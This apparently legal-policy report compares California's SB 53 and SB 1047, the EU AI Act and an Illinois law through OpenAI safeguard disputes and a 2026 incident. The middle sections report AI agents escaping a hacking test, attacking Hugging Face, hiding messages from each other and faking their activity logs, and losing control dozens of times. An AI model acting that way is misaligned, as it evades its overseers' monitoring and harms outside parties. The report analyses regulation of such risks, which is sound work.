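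The attorney general could also use SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The system card's introduction describes the High rating as "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader might take to mean all of them. But the system card also explains the omission, and the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would give OpenAI a further defence. That exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI's good faith would matter less to that claim, except perhaps to the size of the fine.

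### Whether a clarification can cure a breach

OpenAI published its explanation on the day it released the model, early enough to inform customers. But the disputed safeguards were for internal use, which had begun before the release. Any breach might therefore have begun in January, when SB 53 took effect, or when large-scale internal use started, if that was later.

If the clause had always meant what OpenAI later wrote, there was no breach. If the clause originally meant something else, the note in the system card changed OpenAI's promise. SB 53 lets a company weaken its promise, but nothing in the law suggests that a change excuses earlier conduct. A material change would also have required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, by 7 March. OpenAI wrote only that it would make its meaning "more explicit in future versions", and the April 2025 version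 was still current when it published its new legal document in May.

OpenAI could argue that the note counts as the modified framework and the note's explanation as the justification. A judge might accept that, since the law sets no standard for justifications. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the note changed the framework while also maintaining that the framework had always meant the same thing.

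### What has happened since

No public investigation, lawsuit or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, so an undisclosed one is possible. OpenAI continued to release models with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. The next, in March, was *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the company's first general-purpose model to have them.

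The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the intrusion doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged the earlier model, but it does show that the lack of a test for autonomy soon mattered.

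The July intrusion exposed a similar problem with the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably reached it, but acknowledged that this was open to dispute because "all severity levels" might require more severe flaws than those the models had used.

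In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. This time the complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier for dangers such as loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework instead. The company again said it was confident it had complied.

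The September complaint depends less on interpretation, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI might have kept its promise to assign tiers but not published them. But SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, so it would still have to explain why the results were missing.

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The state brought the case under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Broken safety promises can therefore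 lead to a lawsuit without SB 53, although the state sued only after the models had attacked another company.

### The author as interpreter

Other developers have offered convenient readings of their own rules. Gallagher writes that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. In 2025, a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A numerical threshold is easier to check than "long-range autonomy", but xAI could still dispute which models the threshold covered.

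Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that it had run more.

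Johnston called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company need only choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it until it changes the plan. The law did give outsiders a text to check, and they found a plausible breach within days, largely because OpenAI had been candid about its monitoring and tests. But nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding what the clause meant before the model was released. OpenAI's interpretation also made the promise harder to enforce in future, because the safeguards now depend on a level of autonomy that the company cannot reliably measure.

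## The Hugging Face intrusion and what SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. No physical injuries have been reported.

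Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion to California and whether it broke its own framework are separate legal questions, though news coverage tends to merge them. A company breaks SB 53 if it skips a promised safeguard, even if nothing goes wrong, and it may have to report an incident even if it kept all its promises. A state official has said publicly that OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion, but nobody has settled whether it broke its framework.

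### Four kinds of reportable incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

| Kind of incident | What fits the intrusion | What is missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | Nothing clearly | Death or injury |
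| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack without human oversight, by models outside their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Agents falsified some of their activity logs | Whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and whether the exclusion for evaluations applies |

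The clause on loss of control would cover the intrusion if it didn't require death or bodily injury. Lawmakers chose that limit late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis lists, among the final amendments, a change restricting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers didn't apply the limit consistently, because the definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter also counts a theft of weights that damages property. If the reporting clause on loss of control had included property damage, OpenAI might well have had to report the intrusion.

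The catastrophic-harm clause doesn't cover the intrusion because the harm was too small. The models did two of the things on SB 53's list, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But the clause requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a risk normally materialises when the feared event happens, which here means mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A near miss doesn't count on that reading, though a lawyer could argue that the clause includes a small harm from a risk that might have produced a much larger one.

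The deception clause, the fourth category, is the hardest to apply. It is the only category with an exclusion for evaluations, and the exclusion covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

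SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a model's deception when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, such as one that tempts a model to lie to researchers so it can disable its monitoring software. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise developers would have to report tests that worked as intended. OpenAI, however, was testing whether its models could hack. If a model falsifies its logs during a hacking test, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the researchers weren't trying to elicit deception.

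There is evidence of such deception. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR, which investigated the intrusion, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The state would still have to show that the agents did this to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and in a way that demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that one attack on a software company is weak evidence about the chance of 50 deaths. The state could answer that models that hide their actions and attack strangers over a test score might do the same when more is at stake. Neither argument is obviously wrong, so the case for a duty to report was reasonable on the fourth clause, though weak on the other three.

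### What officials said in August

The state took a firmer view at an Assembly privacy committee hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation later that month, so Snow spoke before the best public evidence on deception was available.

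A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 wasn't to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair reason to have a reporting threshold, since the agency responsible for catastrophic AI risk has no special reason to hear about the theft of a company's payroll records. But at Hugging Face, AI models carried out the attack, and their developer didn't know what they were doing. California could require companies to report cases like that without requiring them to report every cybersecurity incident.

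Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she added.

Outsiders can't easily resolve her doubt, because they can check whether a company has published a framework but not whether it has reported everything it should. If companies have to report almost nothing short of a disaster, they will file few reports in a normal year whether or not they are honest. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027.

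Even if a broader definition had required OpenAI to report the intrusion in July, the company would have told only the state, because such reports are confidential. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, since the state's reporting portal accepts critical safety incident reports from members of the public, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But Cal OES is required to review only the reports that developers send.

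### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

SB 53's framework duty covers internal work. One of the ten required topics is catastrophic risk from the internal use of models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which is close to what happened. If OpenAI had promised particular safeguards for such a test and left them out, the state could seek a fine, whether or not the incident was reportable.

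By July, OpenAI had designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document. The framework covers internal use of a model only if the model might get around human oversight. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that these models didn't fit that description, but the state would still need to find a specific commitment that applied to the test.

The older Preparedness Framework contains a more specific promise, the disputed one about safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The test was large, with hundreds of agents, but OpenAI could argue that testing a model isn't the same as deploying it. A breach would also be harder to punish with a fine, because OpenAI no longer designated that document as its SB 53 framework.

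The state's lawsuit provides the most direct evidence of broken commitments. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The state also alleges that during experiments OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it uses in its public models.

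Even if these allegations are true, they may not amount to a breach of the framework. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its "internal policies", but SB 53's penalty applies to the published framework, not to all of the company's internal policies. The complaint's title page doesn't mention SB 53. The state's lawyers may have found no framework commitment that OpenAI had clearly broken. They may also have preferred the older laws because those allow a court to order changes, which SB 53 doesn't.

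A safeguard can also fail without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI's monitoring didn't work well enough, because another company had to tell OpenAI what its models had done. That failure would breach a promise to detect any escape within an hour, but it might be consistent with a promise to monitor the models in whatever way OpenAI thought appropriate.

OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation, so it couldn't settle the matter. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

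OpenAI didn't have to give outside investigators access. The public learned a good deal from the investigation about how the models behaved, but much less about how the company behaved, which is what matters under a law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit of whether OpenAI followed its framework would have had to begin with the questions that OpenAI excluded from the investigation.

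### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. He had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. The text of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed supports his claim about reporting better than the claim that other parts of the bill would have applied.

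Under SB 1047, a reportable incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, for example through a critical failure of controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions. The definition did not require an injury and made no exception for evaluations.

OpenAI's best argument would have been that the intrusion revealed a risk without increasing it, since the models were equally capable of escaping the day before and a break-in at a hosting company isn't an attack on a power grid. That argument would probably have failed, because models that have escaped onto the internet and are attacking real systems are more dangerous than the same models in a sealed test environment. OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by relying on it to stay silent.

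The reporting clause had no delayed start, so it would have applied from 1 January 2025, when new Californian laws passed in 2024 normally took effect. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general after learning of an incident, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The second trigger might have mattered more in May, when OpenAI detected irregular activity, than in July. If that activity was serious enough to qualify, the state could have heard about the problem about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

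The audit clause gives Wiener's claim less support. Yearly outside audits would have been required from 1 January 2026, but the bill didn't require developers to finish the first one by July, so OpenAI might not have had one by then. An earlier audit could have found weaknesses in the test environment, but only if the auditor had examined it closely. Calvin claimed less when he told Mission Local that California "could have started to work around" mandatory audits if the bill had passed.

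The duty of care is harder to apply than it looks, because SB 1047 exempted uses exclusively related to "training or reasonable evaluation" from both its ban on unreasonably risky use and its duty to assess a model and install safeguards before using it. An internal hacking test is an evaluation, so the state would have had to argue that this one wasn't reasonable, perhaps because OpenAI had switched off safety filters without making sure that the models couldn't get out.

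The state would have had a better argument under the care duties that began before training. These covered the developer's protocol and its other precautions, and they had no exception for evaluations. But they still concerned the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The state would have needed to show that OpenAI's carelessness created an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale, which the harm to Hugging Face alone wouldn't have proved.

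If the state had shown that, it could probably have sought a fine as well as an injunction. Fines applied from 1 January 2026, and a break-in at another company could count as harm to property.

| Part of SB 1047 | In force by July 2026? | Would it have covered the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report within 72 hours | Yes | Probably |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, but the first might not have been finished | Only if an auditor had examined the test environment |
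| Ban on unreasonably risky use, and safeguards before use | Yes | Only if the test wasn't a "reasonable evaluation" |
| Reasonable care from before training | Yes | Arguably, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |

Wiener is therefore probably right that SB 1047 would have covered the event in some way, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented it. The bill's best-known safeguard, the ability to shut a model down, wouldn't have helped while OpenAI was unaware that anything was wrong. A duty to take reasonable care might have led the company to build a better test environment, or the company might have concluded that its existing one was good enough.

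Eight Californian members of Congress called the bill's underlying concerns "hypothetical" in a letter urging Newsom to intervene. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, later told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead. The intrusion weakens the claim that loss of control was hypothetical, but not the argument that Congress should deal with it. However, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

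### What publicity did

The public learned of the intrusion because the two companies disclosed it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause days later. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

OpenAI deserves some credit for its disclosure, but the case is weak evidence that companies will disclose such failures voluntarily. Hugging Face had already published its account and reported the attack to the FBI, so OpenAI risked being identified anyway. A better test is an incident that nobody else has noticed or traced. A day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI revealed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment. But Mission Local notes that a May incident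 in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website became public only when Reuters later reported it.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents after OpenAI's announcement. The publicity may have encouraged them to come forward, because a company looks worse when its failure emerges after a competitor has admitted one. The publicity may also have led them to search their records for failures they had missed.

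OpenAI also promised to add stronger safeguards for future training and evaluations, according to City & State PA (2026). In August, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A slowdown is expensive, so this is better evidence of changed behaviour than a new policy document. But by then OpenAI was facing government inquiries and preparing to sell shares to the public, and its own staff had reason to be alarmed. It isn't possible to say how much of the change came from publicity alone, and SB 53 didn't require any of it.

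### What older laws did

On 3 August, 15 attorneys general from states without a frontier AI law told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The three states with frontier AI laws are California, New York and Illinois.

The letter told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including its policies for keeping evaluations safe and any staff concerns about safeguards. It warned of penalties if OpenAI lost evidence that later mattered in court. It also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until the company could show it could run them responsibly.

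That last request goes further than anything SB 53 allows California to order, but it was only a request. Following it for long might have made the public less safe, because a developer that never tests its models for hacking ability won't know when they become dangerous. The real complaint was about where and how OpenAI ran the test.

Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month. He served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

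California's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office, during the state's investigation, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless somebody was injured or a model deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth clause describes.

The state says OpenAI otherwise "thwarted" the investigation. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, even subpoenas did not get investigators what they needed. A self-written framework would give them still less, because it contains only what the company chose to include.

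Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state wants civil penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct.

The two legal theories depend to different degrees on what OpenAI said. Part of the unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, so its public assurances are evidence against it. A company that had promised less would be harder to sue on that basis. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, and a court can find one regardless of what the company promised. The state argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Nuisance therefore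 works like a conduct law, although judges have little experience applying it to AI models and may doubt that it fits.

Four private organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite the July intrusion and later incidents, and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Their suit covers much more than one company's broken promises, but private plaintiffs, unlike the state, must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. That is difficult for an advocacy group that no model has attacked.

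Nobody has yet announced a fine or lawsuit under SB 53 over the intrusion. The state's case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court has ruled on its allegations.

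## The European Union's rules on what a framework must achieve

The large American developers also sell their models in Europe, where Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires them to reduce the risks from general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not just publish a framework and follow it. The Act's definition of that term, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the most capable models that significantly affect the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it is much broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

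The Act also covers more companies. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a model falls into this class if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add models that took fewer operations but have equivalent capabilities. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with a powerful model and no income has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

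### A duty to reduce risk, by any suitable means

Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", according to RGPD's copy of *Article 55*. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act is a conduct law because Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" risks. A developer that honestly assesses its model, finds a serious danger and does nothing about it has broken the Act, regardless of what is in its framework. Article 55 would have required OpenAI to mitigate the risk of a misaligned model under either reading of the clause it disputed with the Midas Project.

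Article 55 lets a developer use whatever measures work, and it doesn't mention classifiers, staged releases or shutdown switches. It resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, except that the European Commission judges the developer's conduct first and the EU's courts review the Commission's decision. It also shares that duty's main weakness, which is that it doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

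### What the code fixes and what developers choose

The EU addresses that vagueness with a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply with Article 55. A company that signs the code agrees to write and implement a "state-of-the-art" framework. The table shows what the chapter specifies and what it leaves to the company.

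| Item | What the code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Four that everyone must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which further systemic risks it identifies |
| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers for each of the four, based on capabilities, with at least one that the model hasn't reached | Where each tier begins |
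| Acceptance criteria | A written justification and a safety margin | How much risk to accept, and how wide the margin is |
| Decision to proceed | No development, release or use unless the developer has judged the risks acceptable | The judgement itself |
| Safeguards | They must stand up to deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Outside evaluation | Mandatory, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to hire |
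| Security goal | Protection against insiders and capable criminal groups, at least | Whether to aim higher, for example at hostile states |
| Report to the AI Office | Its contents, and delivery by the day of release in most cases | The argument that the risks are acceptable |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How much detail the severity calls for |

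The tiers work much like the capability thresholds in the companies' existing frameworks. Before release, the developer tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the result with its tiers. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. The rule covers development and internal use as well as sale. The estimates can be qualitative, so a developer may call a risk "moderate" without giving a number.

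The rules set a firmer minimum for security. Every developer must plan for a hostile group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Developers must also use a list of specific measures, such as encrypting the model's weights, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. These requirements are close to a fixed safeguard, although they don't apply to models weaker than one that anybody can already download.

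The EU's rules on outside evaluation are also much stricter than California's, which let a developer report that no outsider took part. The evaluators must be independent, and Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days suitable for most evaluations. A developer can skip outside evaluation only if the new model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

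The code defines "appropriate", a word that lets a developer promise very little under SB 53, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. "Best practice" means what developers of such models accept as working best. A company that falls well behind its competitors would therefore struggle to call its safeguards appropriate. If all the companies relaxed their safeguards together, best practice would decline too, as it could have under SB 1047. The code partly guards against this by requiring, in several places, state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

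At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate. American lawmakers have mostly left out these two kinds of audit, but under the EU rules the company audits itself.

### A developer with a very high threshold

Suppose a signatory measures the biological weapons risk of its model by having novices attempt a long laboratory procedure with harmless materials. They complete 20 per cent of the steps without the model and 60 per cent with it. The company's framework accepts any result below 95 per cent, less a safety margin of five points, so the effective limit is 90 per cent. Because the result is under that limit, the company adds no safeguards and prepares to release the model.

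The framework has the right form, because its tier is measurable and concerns a capability, the model hasn't reached that tier, and there is a margin. But the code also requires the company to justify how its tiers and criteria *ensure* that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could ask why a model that triples what a novice can do needs no protection. It could also point out that OpenAI's second tier for weapons starts at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which is evidence that a 95 per cent threshold isn't appropriate.

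An objection to the safety margin would be weaker. The AI Office could argue that five points is too little for a small study, since the testers may have missed some of what the model can do. But even a 20-point margin would put the limit at 75, still above the model's score. A margin protects the public when a model is near a sensible threshold, but it does very little when the threshold is far too high.

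To impose a penalty, the Commission would have to rely on Article 55, because the code isn't law. It would argue that the company assessed a systemic risk and then failed to mitigate it. Before that, the AI Office could demand the company's documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could ask the company to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

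The company would answer that officials can't punish it for choosing 95 per cent, because neither the Act nor the code contains a figure for acceptable risk. This is a reasonable point, but the Commission would only need to show that the company's reasons didn't support its conclusion, not that the right figure was 50 or 60. That should be fairly easy in this example. It would be much harder if the company had chosen 65 per cent, screened conversations for dangerous requests and explained its choice carefully.

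California's attorney general could do almost nothing about the same framework. The framework describes a threshold and how the company tests for it, which is all SB 53 requires on that topic. The company would have to publish a summary of the 60 per cent result and could then release the model.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the code's other parts, on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

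Signing the code doesn't guarantee a strong framework. The framework that xAI published that month lacks specific capability thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement for measurable tiers, unless xAI gave the AI Office a fuller document than it gave the public.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta could use its own risk categories and a different kind of report, but it would still have to show that it evaluates its models, mitigates systemic risks, reports incidents and keeps the models secure. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines aren't binding, but the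 Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as the basis for its enforcement.

Signatories to the code have a clearer way to comply with the Act, but they are not immune from enforcement. Samwald and colleagues write that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that completed every step could still have done too little to mitigate risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

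The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. In the earlier example, such a company saved more than $9 million by skipping a promised test. Even a 1 per cent chance of the full European fine would cost it $15 million on average, although the Commission is very unlikely to impose the maximum for one skipped test.

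The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

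The main test of these rules concerns OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion and a similar escape in which an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It hasn't announced a fine or a recall.

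Any investigation will have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators are unlikely to have meant that phrase to include an accidental escape onto the internet.

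The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because the article covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the exemption removed all development from the Act. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to exempt the research itself but require a company that sells a model in Europe to manage the risks that arose while building it. Models that a company never intends to sell would then not be covered. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it expressly covers internal use.

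The rules on incident reports differ just as sharply. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. A headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI may have notified officials only after disclosing the attack publicly, or Benifei may not have known about the notice.

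Since the code appeared, the EU has also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It didn't postpone enforcement against general-purpose models.

Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect. They must read long technical reports from several companies that release new models every few months. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission already faces criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

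### Too weak, or more than the Act allows?

Critics who want stricter rules object that developers still choose the most important thresholds. A company that decides how much risk is acceptable can set the limit so high that the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk never stops it. Months after the code's publication, SaferAI's researchers gave every company low scores for defining acceptable risk, which gives this objection some support.

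The code's defenders can reply that a company doesn't have the final say on its threshold, because it must explain its choice to officials who can test the model and see what competitors do. This should deter a threshold as extreme as the one in the example. It will do less to deter a moderately weak one, because officials have no agreed figure to compare it with and no court has ruled on what Article 55 requires. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing thresholds it considers clearly too high, without having to decide on the ideal one.

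Industry critics have the opposite complaint. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in some details. It includes forecasts of when a company's models will reach the next risk tier and a description of how the company plans to develop its model over the next six months, neither of which Article 55 mentions. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation, treats internal testing as an alternative to independent testing, whereas the code usually requires both.

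The chairs who led the drafting answer, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the chapter specifies "a way of complying" and is voluntary. That is legally correct, since a company that satisfies Article 55 by other means can't be fined for breaking the code. In practice the code is harder to ignore, because a company that rejects it has to persuade the Commission that something else works as well. Still, Meta's objection is much weaker against the code's central requirement, that a developer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing a model. A developer that skips this step can hardly claim to have assessed and mitigated the risk.

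### Official review in place of public scrutiny

European officials see much more than the public does. Signatories must give the AI Office their full, unredacted frameworks within five working days of approving them. For each model, they must also send a report with all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the conditions under which the company's safety argument would fail. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

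Companies publish only summaries, and do so only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what they send to the Commission.

In California, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because the company's framework and system card were online. A European watchdog with only a summary might not have known the promise existed. But the AI Office could have asked OpenAI for evidence that outsiders lacked, such as how many employees used the model and what the monitoring had found.

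A company subject to both laws can face scrutiny from both outsiders and regulators. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves both laws, while the AI Office examines the longer European version. But if the AI Office accepts a weak justification there, outsiders will struggle to find out. They also can't see what the AI Office found insufficient in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, so other developers can't learn from those mistakes.

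## Illinois audits and the proposals for fixed duties

Illinois gives a private auditor access to a company's internal safety work, much as the EU does for its AI Office, but Illinois also requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise follows SB 53 closely, with the same ten topics and $500 million revenue threshold. MeriTalk SLG reports that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

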